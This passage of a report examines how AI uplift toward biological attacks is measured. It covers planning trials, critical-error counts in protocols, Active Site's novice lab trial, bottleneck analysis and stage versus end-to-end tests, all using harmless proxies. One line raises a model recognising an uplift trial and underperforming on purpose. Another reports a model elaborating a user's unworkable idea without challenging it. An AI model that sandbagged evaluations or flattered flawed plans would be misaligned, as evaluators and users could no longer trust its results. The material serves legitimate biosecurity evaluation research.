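Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND published a trial in the same month in which participants did have to produce a whole plan. The 36 participants worked in teams of three, with up to 80 hours each over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and the rest also had one of two AI models. Experts then judged how workable the plans were. Teams with one model scored slightly below the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly above, but neither difference was significant. The models were public versions that often refused to help, so the result is limited evidence of their ability. Both trials also predate today's leading models.

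### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic's 2025 trial covered planning for a single stage, acquisition. According to the Future of Life Institute, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan. The control group had basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group.

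That is a large gain, but a ratio doesn't show how good the plans were. A rise from 10% to 25% and a rise from 36% to 91% both multiply the starting figure by about two and a half.

Anthropic also ran a harder trial with PhD-level biologists who had no background in weapons or defence. The participants had to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders scored each protocol out of 96 points and separately checked it for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The table gives the average number of critical errors, from the system cards Anthropic published in November 2025 and April 2026.

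| Who wrote the protocol | Days allowed | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | Not applicable | 4.0 |

Errors fell overall, but not steadily. Users of Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than users of the older Opus 4.5. However, they had one day less to complete the same 16 hours of work, and each group had only ten people, so this is weak evidence that the newer model was worse. The 12 biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six with only the internet, but none of the 12 wrote a complete protocol, and ten made at least four critical errors.

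The control group affects the result almost as much as the model does. Participants with Opus 4.5 scored 66.8% on the rubric, a third higher than the 49.8% for Opus 4. But the measured uplift rose only from 1.82 to 1.97 times, because the control group in the later trial also had four days instead of two and scored higher. The ratios imply that controls scored about 27% in the earlier trial and 34% in the later one. Opus 4.5 would have shown an uplift of 2.4 times against the earlier controls. That comparison would be unfair, but Anthropic had said in advance that an uplift above 2 would be an important signal, and 1.97 is close enough to that threshold for details like the controls' time limit to matter.

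In a separate trial in April 2026, ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic attack. Several outside experts graded each plan. They found no plan that both showed high uplift from the model and was likely to succeed, and judged the results consistent with those of earlier models. By June, Anthropic was using five three-person teams that combined scientific, operational and AI skills. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers tested the plans and found critical gaps in every one.

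People who already knew the subject produced much better plans. Anthropic found that specialists in virology and weapons defence working with Mythos Preview could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios. This doesn't measure uplift, since the specialists might have managed much of it alone, but it suggests that plans in the other trials fell short for lack of judgement about which ideas would work.

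Anthropic has also tried a harmless planning exercise. In June, six pairs, each made up of a PhD-level biologist and someone skilled in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a complete strategy for protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the other three outscored every pair with a specialist. Graders estimated the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic called this the strongest sign from any single evaluation that the model was approaching its upper threshold.

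The exercise is useful because participants have to come up with something new without designing a weapon. But nobody carried out the strategies, and no pair attempted the task without AI, so the graders had to guess how much time the AI saved.

### How a plan can score higher and still fail

A plan can have a high average score and still fail, because the average gives credit for everything the plan gets right, but a procedure works only if nothing essential is wrong. In an invented example, one plan earns 90 of 96 points but fails because it contains an error that ruins the final result, while a sketchier plan earns 60 points but has no such error and could work.

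AI models can widen the gap between how well a plan scores and how likely it is to succeed, because they can add a lot of correct detail without fixing the plan's central flaw. Graders of the April scenario trial saw Mythos Preview do this when it elaborated on a user's unworkable idea without challenging it. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while other users carried them forward.

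A plan must pass all 18 checks, which an attack tree would show as an AND. Biologists with Mythos Preview avoided about 76% of the critical errors on average. If every error were equally likely and independent of the others, fewer than one plan in 100 would avoid all 18 (0.76^18). Under the same assumptions, about 15% of plans would do so if the average were 90%, and about 40% if it were 95%. The share of plans that pass every check can therefore stay near zero through several generations of better models and then rise quickly.

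Real errors probably cluster, which could make the rise even more sudden. The best protocols written with Opus 4.6 and with Mythos Preview each had two critical errors. If nearly everyone gets the same two points wrong, a model that got them right could produce many complete protocols at once, even though the average number of errors fell by only two. Publishing how often each check failed, without naming what it tested, would help outsiders tell whether errors cluster this way.

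Evaluators also have to decide how few errors are worrying. In November 2025, Anthropic set the threshold at an average below 4.5 critical errors, but warned that this was highly conservative because even one would probably make a protocol fail. By April 2026, it had lowered the threshold to 1.8. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have met the old threshold but was well above the new one. There is a good case for the stricter threshold, since a protocol with four fatal errors doesn't work. But a reader who sees only the April card would not learn that the model had passed the threshold Anthropic had earlier called an important signal.

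A count of critical errors in a written plan can make real-world success look either less or more likely than it is. Someone in a laboratory might notice that a step had failed and correct it, which someone writing a plan cannot do. But Anthropic stresses that there would be a significant gap between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out, because the procedure is difficult for experts too.

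### Long tasks that a model does alone

Human trials are slow, so developers also give models long tasks to complete by themselves. Anthropic built two such tasks in virology with SecureBio, Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science. They require a model to design a workflow and write the laboratory procedures for it. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable.

| Model | Published | Task 1 | Task 2 |
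|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The Opus 4.5 figures are the best of five attempts at each task, which may inflate them slightly. Even so, models made almost no progress on these tasks over a period in which they improved greatly at other work. Anthropic attributed Mythos 5's lower scores to its shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that earn points under the rubric. The score therefore depends partly on how much a model writes, and Anthropic did not treat the drop as a real loss of ability.

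Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on the long tasks, but when it wrote the virology protocol alone in the protocol trial, each of its five attempts contained three to five critical errors. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks are different. But they show that an "end-to-end score" of 0.94 doesn't imply that a model can produce a procedure that works 94% of the time, or even one that works at all.

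SecureBio's agent tests include writing code to operate a laboratory robot. After testing an unreleased model for a week in April 2026, SecureBio described its agent results as strong but less conclusive than those from its question sets.

### Harmless sequences in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work as well as written tasks. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common, harmless three-day procedure in which each day's work depended on the previous day's. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. The researchers supplied the materials and equipment.

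Three of the five people with o1 got through all three days on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Participants who failed could try again, and after two attempts, four people with o1 and three without it had finished. The researchers then tested the final samples for the intended product. One sample from each group failed, which left three successes with o1 and two without.

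Either allowing a second attempt or using the stricter outcome therefore narrows the gap from two people to one. Even a gap of two could easily be luck. If four of the ten were going to finish whatever they used, dividing them into two groups at random would produce a gap of at least two people about half the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that the study was too small for statistical significance and that the results are no more than consistent with uplift.

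Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the completion rates are higher than unaided novices would have achieved. This help made the test less end-to-end, but it let the researchers see more of the sequence, including things that would never appear in a written test. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT with video and voice often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The final version with o1 seemed to avoid this problem, but users complained that reading its long answers slowed the work.

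OpenAI has tested GPT-5 working with scientists in a real laboratory. The model proposed changes to a harmless procedure, the scientists carried them out, and the model used the results to suggest further changes. Unlike planning trials, this test combines design with feedback from real experiments. It doesn't measure how a novice's clumsiness would affect the results, because trained people did the physical work.

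A simulated test can run without human participants. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes an exploratory test by Sequitur Research, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and plan how to check the results. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no further guidance once the run began. Turner reproduces the system card's description of the test.

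The test suits the case in OpenAI's Critical threshold where a model works without a person. It is much less informative about a novice with modest equipment, because the simulation assumes an advanced and well-resourced facility. Its value also depends on how faithfully the simulator reproduces failures. A simulated instrument behaves as its programmers expected, whereas the trouble at Los Alamos came from the model's errors about particular machines. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for concerning results on the test, so it can currently show how models differ but not whether a given result is dangerous.

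### Small samples and few finishers

A planning trial with a dozen people can detect a large change in average scores, but it can't measure a low success rate well. None of the 12 biologists with Mythos Preview wrote a complete protocol. If one in five such biologists could write one, a group of 12 would still have no successes about 7% of the time. If the true rate were 6%, a group that size would have none almost half the time. The result is good evidence that most biologists with the model would fail, but it doesn't rule out a success rate that would matter if thousands of people tried.

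Larger trials have the same problem when almost nobody finishes. In Active Site's 153-person laboratory trial, few people in either group completed the core sequence. If a model tripled the chance of finishing from 2% to 6%, evaluators with 75 people in each group would expect one or two finishers without the model and four or five with it. Random variation could easily obscure a difference that small.

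Making the sequence easier leaves the AI less room to help. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore argue that hardly anyone in the control group should be able to finish, and by that standard their own procedure was too easy. They recommend dividing a sequence into segments that people can attempt even after failing the one before, and recording the mistakes in each. This yields far more information from each participant, but a fresh start turns each segment into a stage test. It is probably best to record how far each participant gets without a fresh start and offer one only afterwards, so that the same trial gives both end-to-end and stage results.

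### When graders disagree

Most planning trials depend on experts' opinions, because nobody can carry out the plans to see whether they work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that two chemistry experts had rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, or 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. A third gave it 0, so an average score of 2 would not reflect any of the three experts' opinions.

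Anthropic repeated its crop exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five pairs, two of them specialists. This time the specialist pairs scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which submissions were theirs. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, which helped run the exercise, concluded that AI had largely closed the gap in expertise. That may be right, but the graders would also have struggled to tell the submissions apart if they had missed flaws in the generalists' work, and two specialist pairs are too few to be sure.

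Participants' opinions are even less reliable. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought the model helped users most in the fields they knew least about. One warned that people may also be worse at spotting errors outside their own field, which would make the help look better than it was.

### Refusals partway through

Refusals disrupt a long sequence more than a set of separate questions, because one refusal can stop everything after it. If a model refuses 3% of requests, nearly half of 20-step tasks will include at least one refusal. A person may be able to reword the request and carry on, but an automated run may end there.

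Developers try to avoid this by testing versions trained without the usual refusals, though even these sometimes refuse. Refusals were lowering Mythos 5.1's results, so Anthropic took several of its scores from an earlier version of this kind. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much refusals can vary between variants of one model. An early variant with some safeguards switched off rarely refused one sensitive set of tasks. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

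### Results that arrive too late

Developers rarely allow enough time for a long human trial before release. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, three weeks after SecureBio received access. That is enough time for question sets and agent tests, but Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that designing, approving, running and interpreting a laboratory study takes weeks to months. Their results appeared in December 2025, a year after OpenAI released o1 and several months after GPT-5.

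Planning trials are quicker, but they still take long enough that Anthropic runs them on an earlier version of the model and uses automated tests to check that the released version is comparable. If the earlier version is weaker in some way that those tests miss, the trial will understate what the released model can do.

Anthropic's June and September cards no longer include the controlled protocol trial, so there are no public figures to compare with Mythos Preview's 4.3 critical errors. MCNAIR, the outside group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, urges the company to run more evaluations with people and to involve third parties in designing new ones. Repeating the old trial with the same time limit and a larger control group would be a cheap way to start.

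For laboratory work, Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running a few large studies, perhaps jointly across several organisations, to find exactly where AI helps. Evaluators could then recreate those moments in video, sound and text, and test each new model on them within days.

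## Finding the bottleneck

Specialists disagree about what stops most would-be biological attackers. Some say it is a lack of hands-on skill. Others think that barrier is overrated, and some see the main difficulty in materials, organisation or the later stages. The answer affects how much a test of a given stage matters. If novices fail mostly at laboratory work, a model's rising scores on written questions are less alarming than if novices fail for lack of instructions.

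### The case for hands-on skill

The historical argument is that written instructions leave out much of what makes an experiment work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* draws on state weapons programmes in which staff had detailed procedures but could not reproduce the work until its designers joined them on site. A procedure also has to suit the equipment, supplies and people at the new site, so even a thorough document needs changes its writers could not foresee.

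She expects AI advice to run into the same problem. A novice can't tell whether the advice is right, and even correct advice can convey only what can be put into words. She also objects to treating tacit knowledge as a set of tips that somebody could write down. A scientist may do something essential without noticing it, and pass it on only by working beside a colleague for a long time. A team can also lose its shared know-how when it splits up.

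LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, reached a similar view in *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* (2024), a report for American intelligence officials. They called hands-on knowledge critical and thought AI "highly unlikely to provide dramatic capabilities to an unskilled actor". But they were judging the models of early 2024, which they rated no better than a web search for some purposes, and they advised repeating the analysis at least once a year.

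Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from mentors and not from reading, a claim that depends less on the date. If she is right, a model that has read more may be no better at teaching those skills.

### The case that skill is overrated

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments may create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They identify elements of a successful technical project that a model can put into words. They also report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a difficult laboratory procedure, and conclude that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. The conversations show that the models had the information, but not that a novice could have followed the guidance successfully.

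Jia and colleagues at SecureBio argue instead that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps easy skills together with hard ones, which makes the barrier look higher than it is. The table gives their estimates of how long each kind of skill takes to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
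| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that the expert judgement at the bottom of the table is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. They add that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and that thousands of students, some still at school, enter an international biological engineering competition each year.

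Those numbers show that basic laboratory skill is common, but not that someone could acquire it alone and in secret, since most of these students had teachers and a working laboratory. They may be more relevant to a trained person who acts alone.

The Belfer Center at Harvard goes further than Jia and colleagues, saying that language models and open-source biological tools can help substitute for knowledge that used to take decades of experience.

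The two sides disagree more about which skills an attacker needs than about how hard each skill is. Adapting a procedure to a new site is one of the harder skills in SecureBio's table, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks every new site requires it. If she is right, an attacker can't get by on the basic skills. But if a procedure works well enough without much adjustment, most of her historical evidence is less relevant to a small group with modest aims.

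### Materials, organisation and later stages

Skill may not be the main limit. LaLonde and colleagues say that even highly skilled users need access to resources, equipment and biological materials. Their report covers how AI might help someone produce a biological agent, and deliberately leaves out how anyone would use the agent.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticises assessments that stop at that point. Each later stage needs different expertise, and a failure there can ruin the earlier work. Someone also has to make the stages fit together, which she calls the integration challenge. Secrecy makes this harder because covert programmes tend to organise themselves in ways that keep people from learning from one another. She recommends export controls partly because they force a programme to combine equipment that comes from different sources and may not be compatible.

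Her evidence comes mainly from organisations that wanted working weapons and had many people to coordinate. A lone attacker has less to coordinate but also fewer skills, so it isn't obvious whether integration would be easier or harder. Nobody has published a trial that could settle this, because evaluators have the fewest safe substitutes for the later stages.

### What Active Site's trial tested

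The best public evidence on hands-on skill is Active Site's trial of 153 novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in full. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They began with a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid, then attempted three core tasks and an extension task in measurement. All the tasks used low-risk materials.

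Staff gave participants a goal for each task but no procedure, and trained them only in safety and in using AI models. Participants had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

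| Task | Success with AI models | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production, using a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row, the trial's main measure, shows no benefit from the models. But the percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

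The main measure also depends on whether the same people succeed at every task. The group with models had 79 successes at the three core tasks and the group without them had 65, but the group without models had more finishers. Multiplying the three success rates would predict one or two finishers with models and about one without. The actual numbers were higher because successes clustered in the same people, partly since participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. With so few finishers, the result could have reversed if different people had achieved a couple of the successes.

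Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the data from all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that the models made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is compatible with a small harm, no effect or a substantial benefit, but a gain of more than about two and a half times is unlikely. The pooled estimate is more precise than the main measure, but it answers a different question, because an average over five tasks doesn't show which one was the bottleneck.

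The researchers also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. On 21 of them, all but the final step of molecular cloning, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. Active Site's own summary gives a similar result, 16 of 17 steps. These results depend on one another, because someone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts at the first four. More people with models started the tasks, and a group that is ahead at the start will often stay ahead for several steps even if it gets no further help. The pattern is still evidence that the models helped people get started.

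### What the trial says about skill

Of the tasks, cell culture best supports the view that skill is overrated. It depends on careful technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices with only the internet succeeded. Novices with models succeeded about six days sooner, and among people who attended regularly, the difference in success rates was statistically significant (80% against 63%).

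Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits Olvera's view that text is a poor way to teach manual skills. But because anyone can watch videos, they also weaken the barrier those skills pose.

More than four in five people failed each of the other two core tasks, which seems to support the opposite view, but these failures could have many causes besides poor manual skill. A participant might have misunderstood the goal, chosen the wrong supplies, run out of time or given up. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong answers in the cloning task. They also found that people with models asked for their first supplies sooner than people without them, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate.

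The trial provides little evidence about the third view. Staff supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one continuous piece of work. Even the nine people who finished all three core tasks therefore did not show that they could set up a laboratory or integrate the stages.

### The forecasts

When planning the study, the researchers assumed that 53% of the people with only the internet would succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at molecular cloning and 42% at virus production. The actual figures were 55%, 18% and 12%. Their estimate was accurate for cell culture, the task that seems to depend most on a mentor, and far too high for the other two.

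Outside forecasters made a similar mistake. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. The median prediction for all three core tasks was 12% with the internet alone and 27% with both the internet and AI models. Virologists gave the highest medians, 30% and 40%, while superforecasters gave 8% and 16%.

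Virologists may overestimate novices because they have forgotten how hard their routine work once was. This explanation is tentative, since the group was small and its difference from the others was not statistically significant. But it is a reason for caution when evaluators ask experts which stage is hardest, because an expert can know a procedure thoroughly and still misjudge where a beginner will go wrong.

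After learning the results, most of the forecasters who changed their minds became less worried. The median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people with models finished, compared with 5% of the others. The median estimate rose to 0.7%, so a hypothetical fivefold gain in the laboratory led to only about a twofold rise in the estimated risk. The forecasters may have thought attackers face other barriers too, but the question also covered accidental outbreaks, which novices' skills would hardly affect.

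They expected little improvement in a repeat of the trial, with median predictions of 7% finishing with AI models in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They did not yet know how many of the cloning failures involved a mistake made before the hands-on work began.

### How the reanalysis moved the bottleneck

The cloning task began with a choice that participants could make entirely on a computer. If they chose wrong, the experiment would fail however skilled they were at the bench. Hong and colleagues recorded whether each person asked for the correct materials. By that measure, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who asked for any materials chose correctly, but only 12 finished the task. Nearly all the failures therefore seemed to have happened at the bench.

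In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues checked this against the participants' laboratory notebooks. Many had asked for several options at once and so had the correct ones, but used something else. The researchers therefore recoded each participant by what they used in their last attempt.

| Model group, cloning task | First coding | Recoded |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for any materials | 60 | 60 |
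| Got past the computational choice | 56 | 29 |
| Finished the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after the choice | 21% | 41% |
| Failed at the choice | 4 | 31 |
| Failed after it | 44 | 17 |

The second coding reclassified most of the failures from the laboratory bench to the computer, though the participants' results had not changed. Evaluators might have concluded from the first coding that better AI advice would hardly matter, but under the second, wrong advice seems to be a large part of why the models did not help more people finish.

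By one measure, the hands-on work still looks at least as limiting as the choice. If all 60 people had made the right choice and then succeeded at the hands-on work at the same rate as the 29 who actually chose correctly, about 25 would have finished. If instead only those 29 had chosen correctly but all of them had succeeded at the hands-on work, 29 would have finished. Under the first coding, the same calculations give 13 and 56, so the recoding turned one dominant bottleneck into two of roughly equal size.

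Even the estimate of 25 is probably too high, because people who worked out the right choice may also have been more careful at the bench. If the other 31 had half their success rate, the total would be about 18. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly say that nobody can know whether people who chose wrongly would have failed later anyway. The 41% is also imprecise. With only 29 people, its 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

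Coding by the last attempt may introduce its own error. Someone could make the right choice, fail because of poor bench technique, blame the choice and switch to a wrong one. The recoding would count that person as a computational failure, although the original problem was technique. Coding every attempt would show how often this happened.

The recoded figures cover only people who had AI models, so they cannot show whether the models made the choice easier or harder than with the internet alone. Another 17 people in the group never asked for materials. Some had dropped out, and others may have been stuck at an earlier point.

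The same problem could affect virus production and RNA quantification, which each had a step that participants passed by requesting the correct materials. If participants also requested several options at those steps, the published figures may again overstate the share of failures that occurred at the bench.

### What this says about newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect that future trials could find greater uplift, which seems likely for this task. If good advice removed the computational barrier and the hands-on success rate stayed at 41%, the share of all participants who finished would roughly double, from 16% to 32%.

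Hands-on skill would then be the main bottleneck for anyone who had started. This could make the debate over how much skill matters confusing, because both sides would have evidence. More novices would succeed, as people who think skill is overrated expect, but most of the remaining failures would happen at the bench, which would support the other side.

Better advice also helps only if people ask for it and follow it. In the 2025 trial, participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. Their confidence in the models fell between the second and eighth weeks, while people without access became more convinced that models would have helped. According to METR's account of the trial, such studies measure both a model's ability and the user's skill in drawing it out.

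The models could also start to weaken the hands-on barrier. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, 100 routine tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data. A novice who could photograph an experiment and get a reliable assessment of it would need less practice at recognising common failures. They would still need manual skill and would have to notice when something was worth photographing.

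Findings about AI models also go out of date quickly. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models. By September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Most of those that disappeared were failures that no longer occur in newer models. The results on wrong advice in Active Site's trial are of this kind, so they probably tell us little about current models. The results for people with only the internet should last longer, because they depend on how hard the work is and how well novices can learn it without AI.

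### How to look for a bottleneck

The trial and its reanalysis suggest a procedure that evaluators could use for other harmless tasks.

Evaluators should begin by counting how many people reach each stage and how many of those complete it. They should include people who never start, since these are easy to mistake for people who failed at the first difficult step. They should also record time, because a participant who is still working when the trial ends has not failed in the same way as one who has tried everything and given up.

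The next step is to check whether the recorded outcomes measure what they are supposed to measure. In Active Site's trial, the error came from treating a request for materials as proof of a correct decision. A good check is to take some of the people coded as passing a stage and ask whether they would have succeeded if they had done everything after it perfectly. Two coders could judge this independently from notebooks and chat transcripts, without knowing who eventually finished, because a coder who knows that someone failed may go looking for a mistake.

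Counting shows where people stop, but not whether they would finish if they got past that point. To find out, evaluators can give a randomly chosen half of the participants the output of that stage and see whether more of them finish than in the other half. In the cloning task, half the group would get the correct choice at the outset. If that doubled the completion rate, the choice was a bottleneck, but if the rate hardly rose, most of the people who stopped at the choice would have failed at the bench anyway.

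Such a test would need more people than most existing trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40%, evaluators would need about 80 people in each group. Participants who are given the answer also save time, which they can spend on later attempts. A fair comparison would therefore give everyone the same time for the remaining stages, and the same equipment and instructions.

Evaluators can also run this test with and without access to AI. Suppose a model raises completion from 10% to 20% when participants have to make the choice themselves, but people who are given the correct choice finish 25% of the time with or without the model. The model would then seem to help with the choice. If it also helped people who already had the correct choice, it must be helping at a later stage too.

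### A related method for cyberattacks

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers used cost estimates to look for bottlenecks in cyberattacks. They started with representative attack chains, looked at where attackers had already used AI, and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each phase in historical cases. They treated the phases that posed significant hurdles for attackers as bottlenecks, and considered whether the AI abilities seen in safety tests could make those phases cheaper or simpler.

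This is quicker than a laboratory trial and covers whole attacks, including stages that no one could safely test with volunteers. It also accounts for effort, which a success rate can hide. In biology, which has no such record of incidents, an evaluator would have to rely much more on the experts. The virologists' forecasts are a reason to be careful with expert estimates. Experts could suggest which stages to test first, and a trial could then check whether they were right.

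AI also doesn't necessarily make an expensive stage easier. If the expense comes from scarce equipment, better advice may not reduce it, while a cheaper stage that depends on planning could become much easier. Evaluators therefore need to identify both the stage that limits the attacker and the stages the model can make easier, which may differ.

### Why the search has to be repeated

Which stage is the bottleneck depends on both the attacker and the tools they have. The figures below are invented, and each percentage is the success rate among people who reach that stage.

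| Attacker and model | Stage P: choosing an approach | Stage Q: hands-on work | Stage R: joining the parts together | Chance of finishing | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, older model | 20% | 30% | 40% | 2.4% | P |
| Novice, newer model | 90% | 30% | 40% | 10.8% | Q |
| Trained person, older model | 90% | 85% | 40% | 30.6% | R |

An evaluator who identified P as the bottleneck and kept testing only that stage would see the newer model's scores level off near the top. They might conclude that the danger had stopped growing, even if the next models began to help with Q. Neither P nor Q is much of an obstacle for the trained person.

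"Novice" may be too broad a category. In Active Site's trial, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had nearly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture, while earlier experience in biology made no clear difference. Most participants were undergraduates, and their average reasoning score was about one standard deviation above the general population's, so less able novices might get stuck at an earlier stage.

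METR recommends running trials about twice a year and using benchmarks in between, noting that companies released four new frontier models during Active Site's trial. It also warns that the trial directly addressed only one threat model, a novice doing laboratory work with AI. Finding the bottleneck for a team of experts would be harder, because experts are hard to recruit and there is no established procedure to measure novel work against.

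## Choosing between stage tests and end-to-end tests

A stage test gives the model or participant a head start that they don't get in an end-to-end test. Failure is therefore more informative in a stage test, so evaluators who hope to rule out a capability should usually begin there. Success is more informative in an end-to-end test, so evaluators who want to show that a capability exists need to test the stages in sequence.

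### Ruling a capability out

Shah and colleagues describe an "inability" argument, in which a developer uses capability tests to show that a model cannot cause a given harm and so needs no safeguards against it. The argument can hold if the model fails just one stage, as long as every pathway includes that stage and the evaluators got the model's best performance.

Stage tests are also cheap enough to repeat many times. If a model fails 30 attempts in a row, its true success rate could still plausibly be almost 10%. After 300 failures, the highest plausible rate is about 1%. Even 1% may be too high if an attacker can run the model hundreds of times and recognise a good result.

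This argument covers only a model working alone. Suppose a pathway has four independent stages, and a model passes three of them 90% of the time each but always fails the fourth. A technician passes the fourth stage 90% of the time but each of the others only 20% of the time. Alone, the model never finishes the pathway and the technician finishes it 0.7% of the time. Together, they finish it 66% of the time if the model handles the first three stages and the technician handles the fourth. To rule out this kind of help, evaluators have to show that the people in the threat model still fail at a necessary stage even with access to the AI model.

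### Ruling a capability in

Success at one stage does not show that a model can complete the whole process, because another stage may be impossible. Even a model that passes every stage separately might be unable to use its own output from one stage in the next.

A complete run is much stronger evidence. A single success is enough to show that the model can finish the sequence, though not how often. But if the proxy leaves out the hardest stage or starts halfway along the pathway, success shows only that the model can do the part it tests.

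Failure in an end-to-end test is harder to interpret. Only nine people finished the core tasks in Active Site's trial, so it would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of finishing. Participants who run out of time might have succeeded with another month, and the result applies to models that companies may already have replaced. Anterola and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model recognises an uplift trial and underperforms in it.

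### Predicted and observed completion

Evaluators learn most when they run both kinds of test and compare the results. Suppose a sequence has five stages, and a model or group of people passes each one 80% of the time in separate tests. If the stages are independent, the product rule predicts that about 33% of attempts (0.8^5) will succeed from start to finish.

If only 10% finish, either errors in one stage are making the next one harder, or the handovers between stages are failing, for example because an agent loses track of a file it needs. If 50% finish, the stages may require correlated abilities, or people may be noticing their mistakes and recovering. The invented figures below show how each explanation could produce the result.

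| Observed | Explanation | Figures that would produce it | What to test next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Errors carry forward | 80% success at the first stage, 59% at each later one | Correct the output of each stage before the next begins, but leave the handover to the participant |
| 10% | Handovers fail | Each of the four handovers works 74% of the time | Leave the errors in, but pass the right output to the next stage |
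| 50% | Abilities are correlated | Half the group passes each stage 98% of the time, the other half 62% | Give the same people every stage test and compare their individual results |
| 50% | People recover from errors | They notice 44% of failures and try again, with the usual 80% chance | Repeat the sequence without second attempts |

The explanations have different implications for risk. A handover failure does little to reduce risk, because a person or simple software might do the handover for the model. Carried errors are a more serious obstacle, but a model that learned to check its own work could overcome them quickly. If abilities are correlated, there is a group that finishes about 90% of the time, which the average doesn't show, and the threat model should treat that group as a separate actor. If people are recovering from errors, the stage tests were too strict, and evaluators should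 allow second attempts.

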